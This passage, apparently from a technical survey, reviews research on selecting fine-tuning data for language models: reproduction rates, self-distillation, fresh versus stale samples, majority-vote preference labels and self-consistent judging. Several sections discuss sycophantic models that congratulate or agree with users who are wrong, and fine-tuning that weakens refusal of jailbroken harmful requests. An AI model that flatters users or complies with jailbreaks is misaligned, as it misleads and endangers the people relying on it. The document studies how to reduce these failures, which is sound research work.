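The whole dataset took more than 15 million runs. The study also tested only one model, using answers of a few words that a program can compare with a reference. A long demonstration might contain nine claims the model could have made and one it couldn't, and SliCK has no rule for scoring that. Developers have still used the general idea. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers aligned their instruction-tuning examples with what the models had learned in pretraining.

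### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

Developers can also relabel Unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half known and half Unknown, and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". The model trained on the original answers with early stopping answered every test question and got 43.0% right, while the model trained on the new labels answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right.

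Out of 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Accuracy also declined less in long training with the relabelled set. After 50 passes, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8%, while the model trained on the original answers had dropped to 38.8%.

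Here a reproduction rate helps to teach honest conduct, because a model should not confidently give an answer that never appears in 170 attempts. Substituting "I don't know" would make no sense for the restaurant warning, because a model that never warns the user about his savings can almost certainly still say that restaurants fail.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found the same effect, so it isn't peculiar to PaLM. They trained the smallest, a Qwen 2.5 model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts held back from training. Accuracy rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Without the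 Unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

Learning new facts could damage old ones for several reasons. The model might learn a general habit of answering without grounds, it might run out of room to store facts, or the new facts might disturb old ones that have similar internal representations. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sorts completely. With a million new facts, the spliced names reduced accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the codes reduced it by at most 4. A habit of guessing or a lack of storage should have done similar damage in both cases. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, they also mixed pieces of code into the spliced names. The loss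 of accuracy rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the new names came closer to real cities in the model's internal representation.

They explain this with a simple model of memory. Suppose each subject x has an internal vector k_x, its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The network stores facts in a matrix W, the sum of u·kᵀ over all stored pairs, and scores answer y for subject x as u_yᵀ W k_x. A training step on a new fact then changes the scores for an old subject by

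```
change = (a term that depends on the answers) × (k_new · k_old)
```

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because their keys overlap. Training on the code produces an equally large update, but it affects little else because the code's key overlaps with almost nothing.

This complicates filtering by reproduction rate. Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee are both invented, so the model could not have known either, yet one is far more harmful than the other. The score indicates that a fact is new but not how disruptive it will be.

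Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to keep the new facts. They trained the model for one pass on known facts only, froze a copy, and continued training on everything with an added penalty:

```
loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ · KL(frozen copy ‖ model in training)
```

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty discourages the model from changing its outputs more than the demonstrations require. This method, called *self-distillation*, cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% without the penalty. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, protected the old facts about as well, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

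Self-distillation also helped on more ordinary data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following set, standard fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the self-distilled model's replies over those of a common baseline 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard model's replies.

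A supplementary result also counts against a strict filter. Training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from roughly 15% to 4–5%, while standard training, which included Unknown facts, left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practicing easy recall may make weakly known facts harder to retrieve.

### Demonstrations in the model's own words

A demonstration can have a low reproduction rate even when the model has all the knowledge in it, because a person or another model wrote it in an unfamiliar style. For each token, fine-tuning pushes up the token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A token with p = 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and one with p = 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Many large pushes on unfamiliar wording move the weights further than the content requires, which can harm other abilities that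 depend on the same weights.

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed a model each instruction with its reference answer, asked it to write its own response using the answer as a guide, and fine-tuned it on those responses. They too call this self-distillation, though it changes the data and adds no penalty. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on the original demonstrations of software function calls lowered its GSM8K score from 29.4% to 21.5%. With the rewritten demonstrations, the score was 29.1%, and the model learned the function calls slightly better.

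The effect on safety was larger. Dolly is a set of everyday instructions with no particular connection to harm, but fine-tuning on it reduced how often the model responded safely to harmful requests with a jailbreak attached (text designed to get around a model's refusals). The rate fell from 88.9% to 26.5%, compared with 72.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten data. Yang and colleagues detected refusals by keywords and used one fixed set of attacks, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points.

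For mathematics, they kept a rewrite only if its final answer matched the original's, and otherwise used the original. A demonstration of conduct has no final answer to compare. A model that tends to congratulate people might rewrite "you could lose everything" as "every venture carries some risk", which would be easier to learn but would no longer teach the model to give a clear warning. Someone other than the model has to check that each rewrite still teaches the intended behavior.

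A developer can also choose among existing responses instead of rewriting them. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose GRAPE, which collects several responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. GRAPE requires no sampling from the model, because one pass over each candidate gives its probability. In a test on code, mathematics and logic, using candidates whose answers had already passed a check, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 when trained on GRAPE's selections, 38.8 when trained on responses from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, and 31.7 when trained on three times as many randomly chosen responses. On general instruction data, GRAPE beat random choice by 2.5 to 3.8 points across three models.

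GRAPE keeps every prompt, so it can't discard a topic the way a reproduction-rate threshold can, but it can still discard the response that teaches the intended lesson. If the candidates for the restaurant prompt were a warning and a congratulation, GRAPE would keep the congratulation because the model is more likely to write it. The method is safe only when every candidate teaches the intended lesson, which the answer check ensured in the experiment on code and mathematics.

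Training data can also fit a model too closely. Zhang and colleagues trained models on solutions written by an already fine-tuned version of the same model. In their code, mathematics and logic test, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 when trained this way, compared with 36.8 when trained on the existing dataset from which the instructions were taken. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety.

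### Fresh samples and stale ones

A model changes as it trains, so text that was typical of it at the start may not be typical later. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by training Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and recording the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests. In every method, a program first checked which responses were correct.

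When trained to follow instructions using a larger model's responses, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.2 points on that task but lost 27.8 on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, which draws new samples from the model at every step, it gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct responses, collected once before training, it still forgot a good deal. When they collected new responses at the start of each pass through the data, the two Qwen models they tested forgot little or nothing and learned the task at least about as well as from the larger model's responses. *Retaining by Doing* also rules out two other explanations for why models forget less with reinforcement learning. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most cases, and models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm forgot just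 as little. *TMS* (2026) likewise attributes much of the advantage of reinforcement learning to training data that is updated as the model changes, and approximates that advantage without rewards.

A toy simulation suggests why. It represents the model's outputs as a probability distribution with two peaks, one for old abilities and one for the new task. Training on fixed outside data stretched the new peak to cover the target and drew probability away from the old one. Training on the model's current outputs moved the new peak to the target and left the old one mostly unchanged. This advantage disappeared when the simulated model had only one peak, so the explanation depends on old and new abilities being reasonably separate.

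A consistency filter's scores therefore become outdated along with the samples. A model may reproduce a demonstration 10% of the time before training and 60% of the time after one pass, so a developer who filters only once, at the start, will be relying on scores that no longer describe the model.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, made the comparison on conduct. They wanted models to stop sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They asked a model a plain multiple-choice question and recorded its response. Then they added a remark in which the user favours a wrong option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. For comparison, they also trained on stale responses that the older GPT-3.5-Turbo had written to the same questions. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

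| Training data | Resists the user's wrong suggestion | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Stale responses | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Fresh responses | 89.2% | 89.1% |

The stale data made the model more sycophantic and lowered its general knowledge score by 24 points. But GPT-3.5-Turbo is a much weaker model, so the drop may be due more to the quality of its answers than to their unfamiliarity. On jailbreaks, where the stale responses came from the immediately preceding model, the results were mixed. Fresh data cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while stale data cut it to 11.2%. But fresh data also made the model more evasive. It answered 73.1% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 87.5% after stale training and 98.1% before any training. Stale data protected the small Gemma 3 4B much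 better, with attacks succeeding 3.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% after fresh training.

For their jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model refused the plain harmful request but complied once the jailbreak was attached. The model could therefore produce the demonstrated refusal, but failed to do so on the prompt used for training. A filter that kept only demonstrations the model could reproduce on the jailbroken prompts would have discarded nearly all of this data, even though the data taught the model what the developers wanted.

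### When the demonstration is meant to change conduct

In the restaurant example, one sampled reply in eight gave the warning. If a person wrote the demonstration to teach frankness, that low rate is the reason to include it, because a model that was already frank would have little to learn from it. But the low rate alone doesn't show that the model's conduct is the problem, and the right treatment depends on the cause.

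Suppose the warning quotes a failure rate for new restaurants in the user's city. The model may never reproduce the reply because it lacks that figure, and training on the reply could teach it to make up statistics. A developer can check by asking the model for the figure. If the model can't give it correctly, the developer can remove the figure from the demonstration and keep the warning.

The model may already warn people, but in a gentler or wordier style that isn't counted because the matching rule accepts only close copies. If so, grouping the samples by meaning would raise the reproduction rate sharply, and training on a checked rewrite of the demonstration would teach the same thing while changing the model less.

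The remaining possibility is that the model knows the risks and can describe them, but congratulates people by default. To test for this, the developer could add an instruction to be frank, without saying what to be frank about, and sample again. If seven replies in eight now give the warning, the model can already behave this way, and a filter should keep the demonstration because the model rarely does so without the instruction. None of the experiments above applied this sorting to conduct, but the jailbreak data came from a similar contrast between two prompts.

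In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model using the difference between its predictions with and without a demonstration. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time when the prompt included a demonstration. The demonstration contained the right answer, so the model could have copied it, but the reasoning was sound in all 50 cases they read. During training, the model writes a response without seeing the demonstration. A copy that does see it then supplies probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model's own probabilities towards those. The copy's outputs were closer to the original model's than those of a conventionally fine-tuned model (a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26).

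The method can teach things with a reproduction rate of zero. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on natural disasters that happened after its pretraining ended. It answered none of the test questions correctly before training and 89% afterwards, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98% with the method and 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. A zero rate is therefore a stronger reason to be careful about how a model learns an example than to discard the example.

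The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse on a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the demonstrations in its prompt. It also worked poorly when the desired behaviour was very different from the model's habits, such as getting a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning. That is a serious limitation for teaching new conduct, and none of the tasks involved values. Because the teacher is a copy of the same model, if it still congratulates the user after reading the restaurant warning, it will train the model to do the same.

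Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written examples may be the only one of these methods that works for behaviour a model won't produce even when shown a demonstration, though it somewhat weakens other abilities. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used could reduce that loss, but on these prompts it would also pull the model back towards its old replies. In their experiments, a heavier penalty protected old facts better but made the model learn new ones more slowly, and a developer trying to change a habit would face the same trade-off.

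## Can agreement among answers replace correctness labels in preference pairs?

In mathematics, the labels for preference pairs usually come from an answer key, but some developers have replaced the key with a vote among the model's samples. On grade-school problems, one such method came within half a point of training with the key. Voting works only if the samples contain answers that can be counted and the most frequent answer is usually right, so it applies to conduct only in narrow cases.

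### Fine-tuning on the majority answer

The simplest way to train on a vote among sampled answers is to use the solutions that reach the winning answer as demonstrations, instead of building preference pairs. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sampled 32 solutions to each training question from PaLM-540B and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached the most frequent final answer. They used no answer key and required no minimum level of agreement.

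On GSM8K, accuracy with a single solution per problem rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost the 74.4% that voting had achieved before training. Accuracy with voting rose to 82.1%. Most of the gain depended on including the reasoning in the training data, since single-solution accuracy reached only 61.6% when the data had just the answers. Training on questions from six datasets also raised accuracy on six others, for example from 72.0% to 81.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

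Vote share influenced this training even without a threshold, because a question with 30 agreeing solutions contributed 30 solutions to the training set and one with eight contributed only eight. On GSM8K, wrong majority answers tended to have fewer votes, so they made up a smaller share of the training examples than of the questions.

The gains were much smaller for UL2, a weaker public model. Its voting accuracy on GSM8K was only 6.4% before training, so most of the majority labels were presumably wrong. Training raised voting accuracy to 7.9% and single-solution accuracy from 5.4% to 6.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to model size, but wrong labels could also explain them.

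### From votes to pairs

A preference pair includes a response to avoid, which a demonstration lacks. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), by Prasad and colleagues, uses the same vote to choose both the preferred and the rejected response. Each round has six steps.

1. Collect problems without answers, and have a model write more in the same style.
2. Sample k responses to each problem (eight for mathematics, at temperature 0.7).
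3. Count the final answers, and drop the problem if the most frequent one has fewer than τ votes.
4. Take a response with the most frequent answer as preferred and one with the least frequent answer as rejected.
5. Give the pair a weight m, the difference between their votes divided by k.
6. Train the model on the weighted pairs, and start the next round with the new model.

If the eight votes split five, two and one, the problem passes a threshold of half and the pair has a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A tie has a weight of zero. If all eight responses agree, there is nothing to reject, so Prasad and colleagues sampled eight more at temperature 1.2 to find other answers. The threshold also removes many generated problems that make no sense, because the model's answers to those rarely agree.

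The loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

```
− m · log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )
− (α·m / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺)
```

The first line is the DPO loss multiplied by m, where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. This line depends only on the difference between the two responses, so the model could reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further. The second line counters this by raising the probability of the preferred response. Dividing by that response's length in tokens, |y⁺|, keeps long solutions from dominating, and α sets the line's weight. Because m multiplies both lines, a pair decided by a narrow vote has little influence on the model.

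On the restaurant prompt, where seven samples congratulate the user and one warns him, ScPO would mark a congratulation as preferred and the warning as rejected. The weight would be (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75, the highest possible when both answers come from the same eight samples. Fine-tuning on the majority answer would only teach the model to congratulate, but ScPO would also train it directly against the warning.

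### Results on Llama-3 8B

Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-3 8B, which has had no instruction training. The model is small and dates from 2024, so the comparisons matter more than the scores. After two rounds, accuracy (%) was:

| Training | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 8 | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17 | 51.80 | 14.46 | 18.20 |
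| Pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.11 | 61.25 | 18.08 | 22.64 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.71 | 62.55 | 16.96 | 20.20 |
| ScPO | 63.91 | 71.11 | 19.72 | 24.58 |
| Pairs from the answer key | 64.29 | 72.56 | 20.32 | 26.88 |
| Answer key plus votes | 66.64 | 74.75 | 20.48 | 26.92 |

(An appendix gives the untrained model's voting score on GSM8K as 58.80% instead of 51.80%.)

With greedy decoding, ScPO came within 0.4 points of preference training with the answer key on GSM8K and within 0.6 points on MATH. It beat fine-tuning on majority answers by 7.2 and 2.8 points, respectively. In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) selected data using correct answers instead of votes, and preference training with DPO still mostly beat fine-tuning on correct solutions alone.

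ScPO still used some labels, however. Prasad and colleagues held back about 800 labelled problems from each dataset to choose the settings, including the threshold, and to decide which version of the model to keep. ScPO also trained on extra problems. In the second round on GSM8K, 5,100 of its 6,500 pairs came from problems that a model had written, while the answer-key method used only the existing ones.

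Weighting pairs by their vote margin instead of equally improved accuracy with greedy decoding. In the first round, accuracy rose from 58.53% to 61.03% on GSM8K and from 15.92% to 17.36% on MATH. The gains in the second round were about one point. With voting instead of greedy decoding, the unweighted version did better in one case, scoring 25.58% on MATH after two rounds, compared with 24.58% for the weighted version.

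They also tested ScPO on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a complete table of who lives in which house and details such as what they drink. The instruction-trained Llama-3 8B improved from 11.6% of puzzles solved to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.2% for Llama-3 70B without ScPO training. Training used the test puzzles themselves, without their solutions. In the first round, two matching tables out of sixteen were enough to pass the threshold.

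Such a low threshold can work because two wrong tables seldom match by chance. Vote share predicted correctness better on ZebraLogic (a rank correlation of 0.92) than on GSM8K (0.80) or MATH (0.68). The number of possible wrong answers probably matters at least as much as difficulty. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the correlation is lowest on MATH because its problems are hard, but ZebraLogic was even harder for the model.

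### How high to set the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the pairs more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off by training for one round on MATH with four thresholds. They used the answer key to calculate the margin, which is the accuracy of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones. The surplus in the table is the margin multiplied by the number of pairs, which estimates how many more pairs have the right answer as the preferred response than as the rejected one.

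| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Margin | Surplus | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | | | 14.46% |
| 0.1k | 1 | 6,700 | 18% | about 1,210 | 15.44% |
| 0.3k | 3 | 2,400 | 44% | about 1,060 | 16.34% |
| 0.5k | 4 | 1,800 | 57% | about 1,030 | 17.36% |
| 0.7k | 6 | 700 | 68% | about 480 | 14.76% |

A threshold of 0.1k excludes nothing, because every answer in the sample has at least one vote. Raising it to 0.5k removed 4,900 pairs but reduced the surplus by only about 180. On balance, the removed pairs contained almost no information about which answer was right, and training without them improved the model by nearly two points. Raising the threshold to 0.7k halved the surplus and eliminated almost all the gain from training.

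Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs are too few, and too similar, to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The fall in the surplus is consistent with this, but they did not test it directly. They could do so simply by training on 700 pairs drawn at random from the 1,800 that passed at 0.5k. If that model also scored about 14.8%, the amount of data would explain the drop. If it scored much higher, the cause would have to be the kind of problem that passes the strict threshold.

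The model can often already solve problems on which six of eight samples agree, so it may learn little from them. Xiong and colleagues found evidence for this with Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on each problem they estimated from 100 samples. Training only on problems it solved more than 87.5% of the time did much worse than training on all of them, as did training only on those it solved less than 12.5% of the time. Training on the problems in between did slightly better than training on the full set. These problems remained the best choice when each group received the same total number of samples, but the easy problems probably still produced fewer pairs, because the model gives few wrong answers to them that can be used as the rejected response. Both explanations for the drop at 0.7k therefore remain possible.

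The smaller differences in the table, such as the rise from 15.44% to 16.34%, could also be due to chance. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about half a point, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The drop from 17.36% to 14.76% is much larger than that error.

The best threshold also changes as the model trains. Because the model gave more consistent answers after the first round, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7k for GSM8K and 0.6k for MATH for the second round. A developer could send the dropped problems to human labellers.

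### Why voting stopped helping

Greedy accuracy rose in both rounds, but accuracy under voting peaked after the first. In the second round, it fell from 71.49% to 71.11% on GSM8K and from 25.70% to 24.58% on MATH.

Training a model on its majority answers makes its single answers more like the results of its earlier votes. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in five of every eight samples, and its errors are scattered. A majority vote over many samples is then almost always right. Training on the majority answer might raise the model's rate to seven in eight, so a single sample does nearly as well as the vote, and voting has few errors left to correct. If the majority answer was wrong, training makes the error more frequent, and a later vote is less likely to avoid it. PaLM-540B showed much the same pattern, with single-solution accuracy after training that almost matched its voting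 accuracy before training.

Prasad and colleagues also point to a general loss of variety from preference training, and they found that vote shares rose with each round. Accuracy under voting can still improve after the first round, though. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, it rose again in the second round, from 71.95% to 75.13% on GSM8K and from 27.74% to 30.10% on MATH.

### Votes compared with a reward model

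A developer without an answer key could instead use an existing reward model to rank the responses. Prasad and colleagues tried this with ArmoRM, whose training data included the GSM8K and MATH training sets. For each problem, they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

On MATH, training on the reward model's preference pairs scored slightly higher than ScPO after one round, at 18.06% compared with 17.36%, but it barely improved in the second round and ScPO overtook it. ScPO led throughout on GSM8K. On ZebraLogic, which was outside the reward model's training data, one round of training on the reward model's pairs reduced the share of puzzles solved from 11.6% to 11.3%, while one round of ScPO raised it to 17.0%.

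Much of the difference seems to arise because the reward model more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one, while the vote more often produced ties, which have zero weight and so don't affect training. But the comparison was not quite fair to the reward model, because ScPO dropped doubtful problems and weighted the rest, while the reward-model pairs had neither a threshold nor weights. On MATH, this left about 6,400 pairs for the reward model and 1,800 for ScPO in the first round. Keeping only the reward-model pairs with a large gap in reward might have narrowed the difference.

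The advantage may well shift to reward models on prompts about conduct. Developers often train these models on human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, so such prompts are closer to their training data. Voting is also harder to apply because the replies have no final answer to count.

### Later methods and larger studies

Later work has mostly kept majority voting and tried to limit the harm from wrong votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, train a model on the same unlabelled questions they will test it on. A vote can be wrong because too few answers were sampled or because the model's most probable answer is wrong, and they treat these two causes separately. For problems with two possible answers, they prove that the second cause adds a fixed amount to their upper bound on the trained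 model's error, however many samples or pairs the developer collects.

The method therefore targets only the errors that come from small samples. It draws 32 samples per question and builds several pairs. When the vote share is low, it gives more weight to the pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the vote. These pairs produce smaller updates, so an uncertain vote changes the model less. Compared with a version that ignored vote share, adjusting the weights by vote share raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on a set of 83 competition problems and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH-500.

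Across five models, the full method improved MATH-500 scores considerably, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 74.0% to 80.3%. Results on the science questions in GPQA Diamond were less consistent, as Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.5 points and Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.8. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, training collapsed for the two models that started with less than 1% accuracy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found that prolonged training on majority votes can also ruin a model that starts out much better, with accuracy falling from 44.0% to 2.4%.

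None of the five models has more than 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show how much a leading model would gain from its own votes. The broader question of when training without labels works is unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

Large studies of training data give a less favourable picture of majority filters. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe for teaching a model to reason. In one set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 solutions per question, and GPT-4o-mini picked out those that agreed with the majority. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the selected solutions. For comparison, they used the same number chosen at random, and all 63,200 without a filter. Each column gives the average score in the same subject as the training data:

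| Selection | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers | 62.3 | 26.6 | 47.1 |
| Random | 64.8 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| No filter, twice the data | 65.6 | 27.4 | 51.9 |

The majority filter did better than random selection on code but worse on mathematics and science. Guha and colleagues also tried several other answer filters, including one that used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each solution was correct. None was clearly better than using all the data, and their final recipe did not include answer filtering.

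This test used a stronger model's solutions rather than having a model filter its own, and it used demonstrations instead of preference pairs. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps for another model to learn from. But a wrong label in a preference pair can push the model directly away from the right answer, so filtering may matter more for pairs.

A majority filter also favours easy questions, because a question on which only five of 16 solutions agree contributes fewer examples. Guha and colleagues found that replacing random selection with selection of questions to which another model wrote long responses, which are probably harder questions, raised the mathematics score from 56.6 to 66.0. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a recipe for reasoning about images and text, likewise reports that filtering by earlier sampling accuracy lowered performance, and attributes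 this to less varied answers.

### What the vote needs

ScPO uses the vote count to apply the threshold, choose the rejected response and set the weight. All three steps need a rule for deciding when two responses give the same answer. Prasad and colleagues suggest that asking a model to choose the most consistent response could extend the method to summaries and other open-ended text, but this doesn't produce a vote count.

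In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted ScPO from single answers to more complex outputs called workflows, which are plans for the order in which a system calls AI agents or tools. They converted each plan to a standard graph so that they could count identical plans. But they chose the preferred plan mainly by how well it worked when run, as measured by correct answers or program tests, and used frequency only to break ties.

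The vote also depends on the model giving the right answer more often than any single wrong one. In mathematics, ScPO can sometimes avoid training directly against the right answer even when a wrong answer wins the vote. If a wrong answer gets four votes, the right one three and another wrong answer one, ScPO rejects the answer with one vote. The pair still teaches the model to prefer one wrong answer over another.

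When a model has only two options, its wrong answers all agree with each other. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request in 60% of samples. With eight samples, compliance wins the majority vote 59% of the time, and the rejected response in each of those pairs is a refusal. Refusal wins 17% of the time, and the rest are ties, which get zero weight.

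## Can a model's consistent judgements label helpfulness and harmlessness?

It is hard to count how often long replies about conduct agree, but a developer can ask the model to compare two replies and count its verdicts. The model judges the statement "Reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B" either true or false, so any two verdicts on it either match or differ. Verdicts can also favour a reply the model seldom writes, such as the restaurant warning, and training on labels based on them would then make the model more likely to write that reply.

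Labelling by a model's consistent judgements works fairly well for broad ideas such as helpfulness, which models learn from ordinary text before any alignment training. It works badly when some other feature of the examples is more obvious to the model than the one the developer cares about. The labels can look just as consistent when this happens.

### Cheap tests of a verdict

The simplest test is to repeat the question, but a bad judge can easily pass it. A judge that picks the first reply 90% of the time has a verdict repeatability of about 90%, even though it ignores the content of the replies. Swapping the order of the replies reveals this position bias, because the preferred reply changes with the order.

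A developer can also read a preference out of the same model in two ways, by asking it for a verdict or by computing the reward that DPO implicitly gives each response. For a response y, this reward is β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)], which is high if training has made y more likely than it was under the frozen copy. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods in Mistral-7B, which they trained in a self-rewarding loop where the model writes responses, scores them as a judge and trains on the resulting pairs. Over three rounds, the methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. This is probably because the judge was doing little better than guessing. It was right about half the time on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known answers, and a judge that guesses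 at random will agree with any other judge on about half of all pairs.

Asking a different type of question can reveal errors that repeating the same question does not. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both flights are listed at the same price, the model should also estimate that the price of the first could rise by $100 before the traveller stopped preferring it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) checked such pairs of estimates in six models, for flights, apartments and hotels, and found large gaps, especially between the two types of question. Asking each question many times averages out random variation in the answers but does not remove these gaps.

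### Keeping pairs on which two routes agree

Zhou and colleagues turned the comparison of routes into a filter called Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR). In each of three rounds, SCIR takes two of the model's responses to each of 4,000 prompts. At every training step, both routes predict which response is better, and the model trains with DPO only on pairs where they agree. To reduce position bias, SCIR averages the judge's predictions over two differently worded prompts, each with the responses in both orders. An extra loss term pulls each route's prediction towards the other's whenever the other's confidence is above 70%.

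The model's win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. SCIR raised this rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%, and an external reward model raised it from 10.2% to 15.9%. In the last round, SCIR gained 6.4 percentage points with the extra term and 4.2 without it, so selecting pairs by agreement seems to account for a good part of the improvement. The responses also doubled in length, and the correction may not fully remove the effect of this on GPT-4's preferences. The win rate provides little evidence about harmlessness.

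On RewardBench, labels on which the routes agreed were more accurate than the labels from either route alone. But as the routes become more alike, their agreement should gradually become less informative, because they will start to share mistakes as well as correct labels. This apparently did not matter within three rounds, since the accuracy of the agreed labels kept rising in the instruction-trained version of Mistral.

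A model can also be compared with its own earlier version, as Wang, He and colleagues (2024) do in *CREAM*. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank five responses to every prompt, using the implicit reward. CREAM counts how many of the ten possible comparisons come out the same way in both rankings. The average share over all prompts, C, sets the loss for the next round:

```
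loss = C · DPO(best response preferred to worst)
     + (1 − C) · DPO(worst response preferred to best)
```

If the versions agree on 80% of comparisons, the model therefore trains on each label with a weight of 0.8 and on its opposite with a weight of 0.2. This is a soft form of relabelling. Because C is an average, CREAM makes the whole round more cautious without singling out the doubtful pairs. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of science, social and mathematics questions after two rounds:

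| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-rewarding with ordinary labels | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Labels softened by a fixed amount | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| Labels softened by measured agreement (CREAM) | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External reward model with task labels | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding badly degraded Llama-2's performance. CREAM prevented this, but so did softening the labels by a fixed amount. Compared with fixed softening, measuring agreement added only half a point for Llama-2 and two points for Llama-3, which was a better judge to begin with. For Llama-2, using labels from an external source helped far more than any adjustment to its own labels.

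High agreement between versions of the model did not make their rankings accurate. In CREAM's last round with Llama-3, the two versions agreed on 92% of comparisons, but their ranking accuracy on pairs with known answers was at most 70%.

### Labels that predict each other

These methods judge each prompt separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a whole set of examples together with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for the set of labels with the highest score

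```
U = α · Σ log P(label of example i | example i, all other labelled examples)
    − number of contradictions
```

where P is the probability under a base model, one that has had no instruction or alignment training, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one idea. The contradiction count rules out labels that can't be true together, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without it, ICM could score well by labelling everything "True", since a model that has just read a hundred examples labelled "True" will expect another.

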